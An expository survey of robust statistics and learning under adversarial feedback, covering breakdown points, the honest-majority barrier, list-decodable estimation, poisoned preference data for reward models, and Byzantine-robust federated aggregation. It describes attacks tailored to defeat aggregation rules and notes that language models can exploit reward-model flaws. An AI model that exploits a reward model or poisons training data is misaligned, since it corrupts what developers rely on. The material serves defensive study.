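# How much adversarial feedback a learner can tolerate, and what helps when most of it is hostile

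## Why one half is the limit when reports are all the learner has

Learning from untrusted feedback means getting the right answer from reports when some of the people or machines sending them may be lying. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s under the name robust estimation. Computer scientists study it as data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data, and as Byzantine failure, in which some computers in a network send arbitrary messages. Review sites face it when sellers praise their own products. Developers of language models face it too, because they train their models on the judgments of many human and automatic evaluators and cannot check every judgment.

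In every version, contributors send reports and a rule combines them into an answer. A report may be a score (7 out of 10 for a restaurant), a label (spam or not spam), a comparison (this response is better than that one) or a model update (a list of proposed changes to a model's parameters). Yin, Chen and colleagues study model updates in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). Each worker machine, which could be a person's phone, computes an update from its own data and sends it to a master machine. If the master takes a plain average of the updates, one faulty worker can throw the result off by any amount.

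The *honest share*, written α, is the fraction of contributors who follow the rules. The remaining 1 − α are adversarial, meaning they may report anything, coordinate with each other, and choose their reports after seeing the honest ones. Few real attackers can do all of this, but theorists allow for it because a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also covers spam, carelessness and broken software.

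The share α counts reporting identities, which can be easy to create. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* calls the many false identities that one attacker may run *sybils*. It shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, attacks using sybils are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. A site whose human users are nearly all honest can therefore still have a low α if one dishonest user opens enough accounts.

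### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Honest contributors make mistakes too. If their mistakes are independent and not biased in either direction, they tend to cancel out, and the typical error of an average of n reports shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall the standard result that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to handle even frequent random errors in labels. If each label is flipped independently with some fixed probability below one half, these algorithms can still reach any accuracy short of perfection, given enough data.

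This stops being true when an adversary chooses the errors. The corruption rate then sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. That minimum depends on how the corrupted examples are selected. Under malicious noise, the adversary can overwrite only examples selected by chance, while under nasty noise it reads the whole dataset first and then picks which examples to overwrite. For a corruption rate η, Blanc and colleagues give the lowest error a deterministic rule can reach as η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. At a corruption rate of 10%, the rule would be wrong on about 11% of cases under malicious noise and 20% under nasty noise.

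A related distinction is whether false reports join the honest ones or replace them. In Peter Huber's model, the adversary can only add reports. In the strong contamination model, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use throughout *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary can inspect the sample, remove a fixed fraction of it and replace that fraction with anything. Fake accounts on a review site add reports, while somebody who breaks into the site's database can replace existing ones, including the most informative. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that an adversary who can replace reports can simulate one who can only add or only delete them, and is therefore at least as strong as either.

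### The breakdown point

Suppose ten people score a restaurant. Six are honest and give it 7, and four are hostile and give it 0. The mean is 4.2, which nobody reported. The median, the middle value when the scores are sorted, is 7.

The *breakdown point*, which measures this contrast, is the smallest corrupted share of the data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from where the honest data would put it. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and the usual version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. In that version, the breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n reports that must be altered to move the answer without limit. For the mean, k is 1. If scores have no upper bound, one report of ten million ruins the average of ten reports, or of ten thousand. For the median of ten reports,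 k is 5, because with four false reports at one extreme the two middle positions still hold honest values.

No sensible rule does better than the median by this measure. "Sensible" here means translation equivariant, so that raising every report by some amount raises the answer by the same amount. The proof starts with ten honest reports. Adding a large number λ to the last five gives a "high" sample, and subtracting λ from the first five gives a "low" sample. Each differs from the honest sample in only five places. The high sample is the low sample with λ added to every entry, so the rule's answers to the two differ by exactly λ. At least one of those answers is therefore λ/2 or more away from the answer to the honest sample, and λ can be as large as the adversary wants. For n reports, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which *Discussion of "Breakdown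 and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) credits to Donoho.

The limit of one half depends on the condition on the rule. A rule that always answers 5 has a breakdown point of 1, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes, and is worthless. Davies and Gather add a less trivial case, in which a statistician knows in advance the range that must contain the answer and confines the estimate to it. The error is then bounded, so the breakdown point is again 1, but the estimate can still be badly wrong.

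Scores from 0 to 10 are bounded, so by the classical definition even their mean never breaks down. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical notion very pessimistic and ask the more practical question of what share of the reports must change to move the answer by a chosen amount. With ten honest scores of 7 and a chosen shift of 2 points, each 7 that becomes a 0 lowers the mean by 0.7, so three changes are enough and the mean's threshold breakdown point is 0.3. The median stays at 7 until the fifth change, when it drops to 3.5, so its threshold breakdown point is 0.5.

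The median looks perfect up to that fifth change only because the honest reviewers all give the same score. If their six scores were instead 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, their median would be 6.5, and four zeros would pull the overall median down to 4. An honest majority guarantees that the median stays within the range of honest scores. With large numbers of reports, it stays between the honest reports' quantiles 1 − 1/(2α) and 1/(2α). This interval runs from the 44th to the 56th percentile for α = 0.9 and from the 17th to the 83rd for α = 0.6. As α falls to one half, it widens to include every honest report.

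### The majority barrier

So far the honest contributors have been in the majority. Now suppose ten contributors submit four 7s, four 3s and two 0s. The learner knows that four of them are honest and report the true quality, but not which four. The honest scores could equally well be the 7s or the 3s.

| | The four 7s | The four 3s | The two 0s | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | honest | adversarial | adversarial | 7 |
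| Situation B | adversarial | honest | adversarial | 3 |

The reports are identical in both situations, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer, t, in both. Since 7 and 3 are 4 apart, t must be at least 2 away from one of them. Answering 5 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 2 in each situation. Tossing a coin between 7 and 3 does not help, because the average error is still 2 whichever situation is real. Neither ten million scores in the same proportions nor unlimited computing power would help.

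This is an *indistinguishability argument*. Two situations with different right answers produce the same reports, so no method can be right in both. The argument establishes a limit called the *majority barrier*. When α is one half or less, no rule can guarantee one correct answer from the reports alone. The unavoidable error is 2 points here only because the groups reported 7 and 3. If they had reported 10 and 0, it would have been 5, and on a scale without ends it would have no bound.

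The median of these ten scores is 3, which is right in situation B and wrong by 4 in situation A. If the two contributors who reported 0 had reported 10 instead, the median would have been 7. When fewer than half of the contributors are honest, the median still returns a definite number, but two adversaries can determine which one, even if no one else supports the scores they report.

The argument fails when six of the ten contributors are honest. Any two groups of six share at least two members, and those two cannot have honestly reported both 7 and 3. In general, if a share α of the contributors is honest, any two groups that could be the honest one have at least a share 2α − 1 of all contributors in common, which is positive only when α exceeds one half.

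Honest reports usually vary, though, which lets the adversary cause some error even when a large majority of reports are honest. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. Two bell curves whose centres are slightly apart share most of their area. In one situation, honest data follow the first curve and the adversary adds data from the part of the second curve that lies outside the first. In the other, the curves are swapped. The resulting mixtures are identical, so the learner cannot determine which centre is the true one, even from an infinite sample.

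The trick works whenever the two honest distributions differ by at most (1 − α)/α in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. When α = 0.9, this limit is one ninth. The learner then cannot tell apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are within about 0.28 of each other, so it must accept an error of up to 0.14. When α = 0.5, the limit is 1, the largest distance possible between two distributions, so the adversary can pass off any honest population as any other.

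### What the proof takes for granted

The impossibility depends on four premises. The learner must commit to one answer. It has no reason to think any contributor better than another. It knows nothing about the question beyond the reports. And the adversaries can imitate honest contributors.

Adversaries can imitate honest raters without scoring erratically or inconsistently. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers raters who score many items. The adversaries copy the honest raters' whole pattern of scores, mistakes included, but apply it to a shuffled list of items, so they agree with each other exactly as well as the honest raters do. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the equivalent for numerical data at α = ½, where the fake points have the same distribution as the real ones but are all shifted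 some distance in one direction.

Dropping any of the premises can remove the impossibility. A learner allowed to return a short list can answer "7 or 3" and be certain that the list contains the truth. Trusted data, meaning a few examples or ratings that the learner knows to be honest, can then identify the right answer. Charikar and colleagues expect that the number of trusted examples needed is on the order of the logarithm of the list's length. A record of whose past reports proved correct can justify giving some contributors more weight than others. Outside knowledge helps only if it distinguishes between the candidate answers. A learner who knows that the restaurant deserves between 6 and 8 can discard the 3s, but a range of 2 to 8 leaves both answers possible.

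### Comparisons and reward models

Much of the feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one or score its quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an evaluator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. In its running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source, and the evaluator prefers the second answer. Many thousands of such choices are used to train a *reward model*, usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. That number, the reward, is meant to measure how good a response is.

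The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's choice. If the model puts the chosen response 2 ahead, the penalty is 0.13. If it puts the chosen response 2 behind, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises that response's reward and lowers the other's to reverse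 their order.

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, subtracting a penalty if it drifts too far from its starting behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Evaluators never see most of the responses that the reward model scores, so a false comparison can distort the scores of responses very unlike the two that were compared.

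If a share q of evaluators choose response A over response B, the best-fitting lead of A over B is the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q). Eight votes out of ten give A a lead of 1.39, and flipping three of those votes reduces the lead to zero. If the honest share α is 0.4, every honest evaluator prefers A and every adversary votes for B, the fitted lead is −0.41, and the reward model has learned the opposite of the truth. A single vote has limited influence, unlike a single score in a mean of unbounded scores, but the response with more votes still gets the higher fitted reward.

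*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) shows how many more comparisons a learner needs as the honest share of evaluators, α, falls toward one half. Honest evaluators in its model choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and adversarial ones choose with the two probabilities swapped. If an honest evaluator prefers A with probability p, A wins in the pooled data with probability ½ + (2α − 1)(p − ½). At α = ½, every comparison is therefore a fair coin toss. Above one half, finding the top-ranked items takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(2α − 1)², even when the learner knows α. Compared with an all-honest pool, that is about 25 times as many at α = 0.6 and 2,500 times as many at α = 0.51. If the other evaluators vote at random instead, the multiplier is only 1/α², which is about 4 at α = 0.51 and changes smoothly through one half.

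This argument assumes that honest evaluators agree on the right answer, but for many responses they do not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling their comparisons in such cases does not reveal a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure weighs them. The overall share of honest reports also does not show where the false ones are concentrated, and adversaries who are rare overall can be the majority on one kind of case.

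A learner can be steered even when α = 1. In the experiments in *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), every judgment is truthful, and the manipulator controls only who judges which item. One experiment used recorded opinions from 104 people on whether an AI system's responses were safe. Each person judged three responses and each response got three judgments, with fixed gender quotas. The manipulator used people's past judgments to send each response to those likely to find it unsafe. This raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points on one split of the data and by 5 points on another, compared with assignments made without looking at judgments.

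## Estimating an average when most of the data is false

When honest reports are in the minority, a learner can often still narrow the truth down to a few candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this *list-decodable learning*, a term they take from Balcan and others (2008). A method succeeds if it returns at most m answers and at least one is within a distance ε of the truth, even if it can't identify which one. A list of every score from 0 to 10 would always contain the restaurant's true score but would be useless, so the question is how short the list can be.

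### Counting the possible answers

In the earlier example, the ten scores were four 7s, four 3s and two 0s, and at least four contributors were honest and reported the true quality. A score can therefore be right only if at least four contributors gave it, which leaves 7 and 3. Ten reports can never produce more than two such candidates, because three would need at least twelve reports. The list of candidates always includes the true score, because adversaries can add false reports but cannot remove the honest ones.

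Each candidate needs the support of a share α of the reports, and no report supports two candidates, so there are at most 1/α candidates. The limit is four at α = 0.25 and a hundred at α = 0.01, however many reports come in.

Honest reports usually vary, so one report can support several neighbouring answers. Suppose honest scores fall within 1 point of the truth, and the ten scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are all possible, since each has at least four scores within 1 point of it. The learner picks one, say 4, and sets aside the five scores that support it. Among the five scores left, only 7 still has four supporting scores. The learner adds 7 to the list and stops, because too few scores remain to support another answer. The true answer must share a supporting score with 4 or 7, since otherwise the learner could have added it too. Two answers that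 share a supporting score are at most 2 points apart, so either 4 or 7 must be within 2 points of the truth.

### Averages in many dimensions

Contributors often report many numbers at once. A diner might score a restaurant on 50 qualities, and an update to a machine-learning model can contain millions of numbers. Each report is a point in d dimensions, where d is how many numbers it contains. The learner tries to estimate the mean of the honest points.

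Charikar and colleagues assume that a fraction α of the points are honest and that these have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. An adversary sees the honest points and then adds whatever points it likes. Given at least d/α points in total, where d is the dimension of the data, their method returns on the order of 1/α candidate means. One of these is within σ/√α of the honest mean, up to a constant and a factor of √log(2/α). Ignoring those factors, the error is at most 2σ at α = 0.25 and 10σ at α = 0.01. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

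The typical distance between an honest point and the mean grows with the number of dimensions, but the 2σ error bound does not. In 10,000 dimensions, an honest point with standard deviation σ in every direction typically lies about 100σ from the mean, so an error of 2σ is small by comparison.

The 1/√α comes from a version of the counting argument. The learner searches the n data points for groups of αn points that are *stable*, meaning that every sizeable subgroup has nearly the same average as the whole group. Honest points have this property, because the average of any fraction β of them is within σ/√β of the average of them all. The learner collects stable groups, allowing any two to share at most α²n/2 points, and counting the overlaps shows that it can collect at most 2/α of them. When it can add no more, the honest group must share at least α²n/2 points with some group in the collection.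 The shared points make up at least a fraction α/2 of each group, so their average is within σ√(2/α) of both groups' averages, which are therefore at most 2σ√(2/α) apart.

### How the algorithm finds the candidates

Searching through every possible group would take exponential time. Charikar and colleagues' faster algorithm works because false points that resemble the honest ones can bias the result only slightly, while any that would bias it a lot have to look different, which lets the learner separate them from the rest.

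The algorithm gives every data point its own estimate of the mean. It chooses estimates close to their data points, but requires all the estimates to fit inside one ellipsoid and penalizes the ellipsoid's size. The penalty pulls the estimates together. A false point can influence an honest point's estimate only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid.

Next, the algorithm looks for points that stretch the ellipsoid but have too few others like them. For each point, it checks whether some average of at least αn/2 of the estimates would fit that point nearly as well as its own estimate does. Honest points usually pass because many others are similar. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and solves the problem again. Some honest points lose weight too, but the fraction of weight they lose as a group is at most half the fraction lost by the whole dataset. At least half of the honest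 weight is therefore left when the process ends.

Finally, the algorithm sorts the estimates into clusters and runs again inside each one, halving the search radius each time. It returns the centres of non-overlapping clusters that each contain nearly αn points, and there can be only about 1/α of these. An adversary who controls αn points can still build a convincing false cluster far from the honest one, and the algorithm lists its centre as another candidate.

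### Choosing from the list with trusted data

Charikar and colleagues introduced *semi-verified learning*, in which the learner has the same large untrusted dataset plus a few trusted points from the honest distribution. The learner can use these trusted points to choose from the list.

Choosing among m candidates takes only about log(m) trusted points, because with each extra trusted point, the chance that a particular wrong candidate looks better than the right one shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only triples the number of trusted points needed, provided the candidates are equally far apart in both lists.

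The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a method needs k trusted points and the learner has none. The learner can draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as trusted, run the method and add the answer to a list. All k points are honest with probability about α^k, so after repeating this about (1/α)^k times, the learner probably has at least one answer that came only from honest points. With α = 0.25 and k = 5, the list has about 1,000 entries. So if a problem has no short list of candidate answers, a few trusted points cannot solve it.

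### Longer lists for smaller errors

If the honest points follow a bell curve, later methods reduce the error from about σ/√α to about σ√log(1/α), still with a list of about 1/α candidates. At α = 0.25, the new error is roughly 1.2σ, again ignoring constants. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual techniques cannot go much lower. They look for a group of points that overlaps with the honest group, so they cannot distinguish the honest distribution from a lopsided slice of it. The top quarter of a bell curve, for example, has an average 1.27 standard deviations above the centre.

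Chen and colleagues ask how long the list must be if the learner wants an error of at most ε, where ε can be much smaller than one standard deviation. They assume that honest data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations, and that the learner knows this. The adversary can add points anywhere. The list length they find is

L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

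where log is the natural logarithm and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A list of this length is enough, and no method can guarantee the same accuracy with a much smaller exponent. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

To show that such a list is enough, Chen and colleagues imagine unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how dense the data are at every point. A centre is a possible answer only if the data are everywhere at least α times as dense as a bell curve around that centre. The learner lists possible centres, each at least ε from all the others, until it cannot add another.

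Each location in space belongs to the region of its nearest listed centre. If the centres are at least 10√log(1/α) apart, at least half of each centre's bell curve falls in its own region, so each region contains at least α/2 of the data. With 4/α centres, the regions would together contain at least twice as much data as there is, so the list must have fewer than 4/α centres.

When the centres are closer together, most of each bell curve may spill into other centres' regions. Let q be the share of a centre's curve that stays in its own region. Each region contains at least αq of the data, so the values of q add up to at most 1/α. If all l centres were almost at the same point, the values of q would add up to about 1, and this limit would allow any number of centres.

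Keeping the centres ε apart widens every region by at least ε/2 compared with that shrunken arrangement. Under a bell curve, widening a region of small probability p multiplies its probability by at least exp(cε√log(1/p)), where c is a constant. If each of the l regions starts with probability 1/l, the values of q add up to at least exp(cε√log l). This sum cannot exceed 1/α, so l is at most exp(log²(1/α)/(c²ε²)). Chen and colleagues prove that the regions cannot be unequal enough in size to escape this argument.

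The lower bound comes from an adversary who hides many possible centres within one large cluster. Half of the data form a bell curve around zero, and the possible centres are each 2ε from zero, along different dimensions. If α is 0.25, an honest group around any one of these centres would be only half as large as the central cluster, which already contains almost all the points that group would need. The adversary therefore has to add only a little data far out along each dimension to make every centre possible. With ε = 0.1, Chen and colleagues' explicit formula for this construction gives about 200 centres, all of which the list must cover.

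For the same values, the general formula without its constants gives e^192, or about 10^83 candidates. The minimum is between 200 and an upper bound whose constant Chen and colleagues don't specify.

### When untrusted data saves trusted data

A learner can use trusted data to choose from such a list, which is too long for a person to read through. Chen and colleagues compare candidates in pairs. For two candidates at least 4ε apart, they project the trusted points onto the line through both and check which candidate their average is closer to. A candidate that wins all its comparisons is within 8ε of the truth, so starting with a list eight times as accurate gives the desired error. The procedure needs on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points. The 1/ε² arises because the average of k trusted points still varies by about 1/√k along the line, and that variation must be smaller than the gap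 the test has to detect.

The learner could also ignore the untrusted data and average the trusted points. In d dimensions, the average of k points is off by about √(d/k), so reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² trusted points. Using the untrusted data takes about log(L)/ε² trusted points, so it reduces the number needed only when d is larger than log(L), which is about log²(1/α)/ε². At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 190 dimensions.

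| Honest share α | Break-even d for ε = 0.5 | for ε = 0.1 | for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 190 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 530 | 53,000 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 2,100 | 210,000 |

These figures leave out all constants, which could change them substantially, but they show how the trade-off behaves. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, choosing from the list takes about 19,000 trusted points in any number of dimensions. Using trusted data alone takes 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, 100,000 in 1,000 dimensions and 10 million in 100,000 dimensions. Making the error ten times smaller raises the break-even dimension a hundredfold.

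If an error of one or two standard deviations is acceptable, the untrusted data are much more useful. They can narrow the average down to a list of about 1/α candidates, and the number of trusted points needed to pick one is small and does not depend on d.

The saving at high accuracy also depends on knowing how the honest data spread. Suppose the learner knows only that the honest data follow a bell curve in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Charikar and colleagues show that an adversary can make the pooled data look exactly like one bell curve around zero. That curve could contain an honest group shifted in any direction, as long as the group is slightly narrower in that direction. At α = 0.25, any list of up to 2^(d−1) candidates will miss the honest mean by at least 0.22σ at least half the time. The conversion from trusted points to lists then implies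 that a learner needs at least (d − 2)/2 trusted points to beat that error more than half the time, however much untrusted data it has. The number of trusted points must therefore grow with the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the spread is known.

### The untrusted data and computing time required

The break-even calculation leaves out how much untrusted data and computing time are needed. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that works with a finite sample, but it needs about d^(O(log L)) + exp(L) untrusted points. Its running time also has a d^(O(log L)) term, plus a term doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/ε².

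The power of d arises because the algorithm compares averages over the data with the corresponding averages for a bell curve. It starts with single coordinates, then uses products of two coordinates, then of three, and so on. There are d^t products of t coordinates, and t has to reach the order of log²(1/α)/ε². The algorithm uses these averages to find a smaller space that nearly contains the honest mean, then searches that space exhaustively.

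In 1,000 dimensions, with α = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and all constants ignored, the power of d alone is 1,000^192, or 10^576 data points. The exp(L) term would be about 10^87 even if L were only 200. Accepting an error of 0.5 reduces the power of d to about 10^23, which is still far larger than any dataset, and the exp(L) term is even larger.

Chen and colleagues describe the sample size and running time as fully polynomial when α and ε are constants. This is correct, since both then grow as a fixed power of d, but the power is far too high to run the algorithm at these settings. Their result establishes how much information a mostly false dataset contains about the honest mean, but it doesn't provide a practical way to extract that information. For now, someone who needs an error of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions would do better to collect the 100,000 trusted points. If a larger error is acceptable, they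 can use Charikar and colleagues' algorithm, which runs in polynomial time and needs a number of untrusted points proportional to d/α.

### When almost nobody is honest

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study yes-or-no ratings, where a different structure lets the learner cope with a far smaller honest share. There are n items, and each reviewer rates r of them, chosen at random. The learner also knows the true values of a limited number of random items. Honest reviewers get each rating wrong with probability p, and the other reviewers may submit anything. The learner can recover nearly all the true values if

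α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If honest reviewers make no mistakes and everyone rates one item, the threshold is one half, the same as the majority barrier. It falls to 1/4 with two ratings each and to 1/1,024 with ten. If honest reviewers get one rating in ten wrong, the threshold for ten ratings each is about 1/357.

To see why, take ten items and the reviewers who rated exactly those ten. There are 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and honest reviewers who make no mistakes all submit the true one. If they are more than 1/1,024 of the group, the true pattern makes up more than 1/1,024 of the reports, whatever the other reviewers submit. The patterns can't all exceed that share, so the learner can rule out at least one that doesn't, and it will never rule out the true one. If honest reviewers are exactly 1/1,024 of the group, the others can make all the patterns equally common, and the ratings then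 contain no information about which is true.

Ruling out one pattern in 1,024 is useful because the learner can do it for every set of ten items. Meister and Valiant's method is easiest to follow when each reviewer rates two items. If the learner has ruled out "A is good and B is bad", then B must be good whenever A is. Every pair that includes A gives an implication like this, starting from either "A is good" or "A is bad". One of those two values, which we can call A's informative value, must therefore determine the values of at least half of the other items.

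The learner guesses that every item has the opposite of its informative value and checks a random sample of these guesses against the truth. If all the sampled guesses are correct, the guesses are probably right for nearly all the items. If one is wrong, the learner has found an item with its informative value, which determines the values of at least half of the other items. The learner then repeats the process on the remaining items. For larger r, the method starts with sets of r items, then moves to sets of r − 1, and so on down to single items.

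A few checks cannot guarantee that every item is right. If the learner knows only that no two items are both bad, there may still be one bad item, and finding it could require checking nearly all of them. Meister and Valiant therefore allow a small fraction ε of the items to be wrong.

The same method can extract one group's opinions from a mixed dataset. In Meister and Valiant's main example, a company has product ratings from many customers and wants to know what students think, but it did not record which customers were students. The method treats the students as the honest reviewers and all other customers as potential adversaries. The company hires some students to rate a random selection of products and uses their ratings as the trusted data. It can then estimate students' opinions of nearly all the products.

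The number of trusted answers needed does not depend on the number of items, but it can still be large. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs about 2^(2r)/ε of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the number of items each reviewer rates and ε is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, that is about 320 trusted answers for r = 2 and about 21 million for r = 10. A slower method needs only about r·log(1/ε)/ε, or 600 for r = 10, but its running time grows at least as fast as n^r.

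Both methods also need about n^r reviewers, so that enough people rate every possible set of r items. With 1,000 items, that is about a million reviewers if each rates two items, which a large website might have, but 10^30 if each rates ten. For two ratings each, Meister and Valiant say that following longer chains of implications would reduce the number of pairs the learner needs from about n² to about n^1.5. For larger r, they think it unlikely that any efficient algorithm could use fewer than n^(r/2) sets, which is still 10^15 sets with 1,000 items and ten ratings each.

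## Combining training updates from machines that may be hostile

Training a model across many machines means estimating an average again and again. A server sends the current model to every machine, and each machine sends back an update that would reduce the model's errors on its own data. A one-step update is the *gradient* of the machine's error, the direction in which that error grows fastest, reversed and scaled. The server combines the updates, changes the model accordingly and begins the next round. In *federated learning* the machines are often people's phones, and the raw data never leave them. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) mentions Google's next-word prediction on Android keyboards, a credit-risk model at WeBank and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

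If the server takes a plain average, one hostile machine can set the result. If nine of ten machines send (1, 0), an attacker who controls the tenth can make the average (−1, 0) by sending (−19, 0). Giving the machines fixed unequal weights does not help, because the attacker can make up for a small weight with a larger update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no fixed-weight average withstands even one hostile machine.

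### Three rules for an honest majority

Blanchard and colleagues' alternative, *Krum*, keeps only one update. Let n be the number of machines and f the largest number that might be hostile. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3. A hostile update then has at most f − 1 hostile neighbours, so its total must include distances to at least two honest updates, and the server can choose it only if it is close to them.

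Yin and colleagues proposed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value. The *trimmed mean* drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose two of seven machines are hostile. For one parameter, the honest machines send 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, which average 1.0, and both hostile machines send −10.

| Rule | Result | Most hostile machines allowed out of 100 |
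|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.14 | 0 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 48 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.8 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.77 | 49 |

The three robust rules all give results a little below 1.0. The trimmed mean, for example, removes the honest 1.1 and 1.6 along with the two −10s.

Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, and its error bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum.

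Keeping the number of hostile machines within these limits does not guarantee good training. The proof for Krum holds only if the honest updates are also very similar. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the exact condition. Under this condition, with 100 machines, 20 of them hostile, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about 1/36 of that gradient's length.

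Cao and colleagues tested the rules against attacks designed for particular rules, which some of the team had helped to develop in earlier work. The attacker computes the false updates that push the combined update as far as possible in the wrong direction. The task was to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and 20 of the 100 machines were hostile. Even when every machine had a random sample of the images, the attack on Krum raised its error rate from 10% to 90%, which is no better than guessing. In a second test, half the images of each digit went to one tenth of the machines. An attack designed for the trimmed mean and the median then raised their error rates from 6% to 23% and 43%, respectively.

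### Why honest disagreement lowers the limit

Honest machines usually hold different data, so their gradients differ even without any random noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure this disagreement with two numbers, G and B. For every setting of the model's parameters, they require that

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where gᵢ is the gradient from honest machine i, ḡ is the average of the honest gradients and ‖·‖ means length. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where ḡ is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can keep the error bounded unless the hostile share, 1 − α, is below

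1/(2 + B²).

Earlier theory assumed that B was zero, which gives a limit of one half. That assumption fails even for fitting a straight line. Suppose two honest machines are fitting a line through the origin with slope θ. One holds the point (1, 0) and the other holds (0, 1). The first machine's gradient is θ, and the second's is always 0 because every line through the origin misses its point by the same amount. The average gradient is θ/2, and each machine's gradient differs from it by θ/2. The squared disagreement always equals the squared average, so B = 1. The limit is then one third, so a system of 100 machines can tolerate at most 33 hostile ones.

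The proof is another indistinguishability argument. Suppose there are 100 machines and 34 are hostile. One group of 34 sends gradients that lead the model towards a point z, and another group of 34 sends equally strong gradients that lead it towards 0. The other 32 machines send gradients close to zero wherever the model is. Either group of 34 could be the hostile one. In both cases 66 machines are honest, but 32 of them barely affect the average, so only 34 honest machines effectively oppose the 34 hostile ones. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, although the right answer is near z in one and at 0 in the other.

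B limits how uneven the honest machines' gradients can be. If f of the n − f honest machines send the same gradient and the rest send almost nothing, the average squared length of the honest gradients is (n − f)/f times the squared length of their average. By definition, this ratio can be at most 1 + B². The trick therefore works when (n − f)/f ≤ 1 + B², or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 100 machines and B = 1, the factor multiplying G² rises from 0.14 with 10 hostile machines to 3 with 30 and 33 with 33. If B were zero, 30 hostile machines would give a factor of 0.75.

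Allouah and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with ten honest machines, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine hostile machines that reversed their gradients. They tried Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median, each applied after averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the machines were hostile. The formula gives a limit of one quarter when B² = 2. However, they know of no rule that works up to the theoretical limit, so a better rule might have tolerated more hostile machines in this test.

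### When a plain average does better

These limits assume that hostile machines can send any update, but some attackers can only change labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a secure email system in which a few users mark spam as legitimate. Their machines still run the normal training software on real messages, which limits how far their updates can be from the average of the honest machines' updates.

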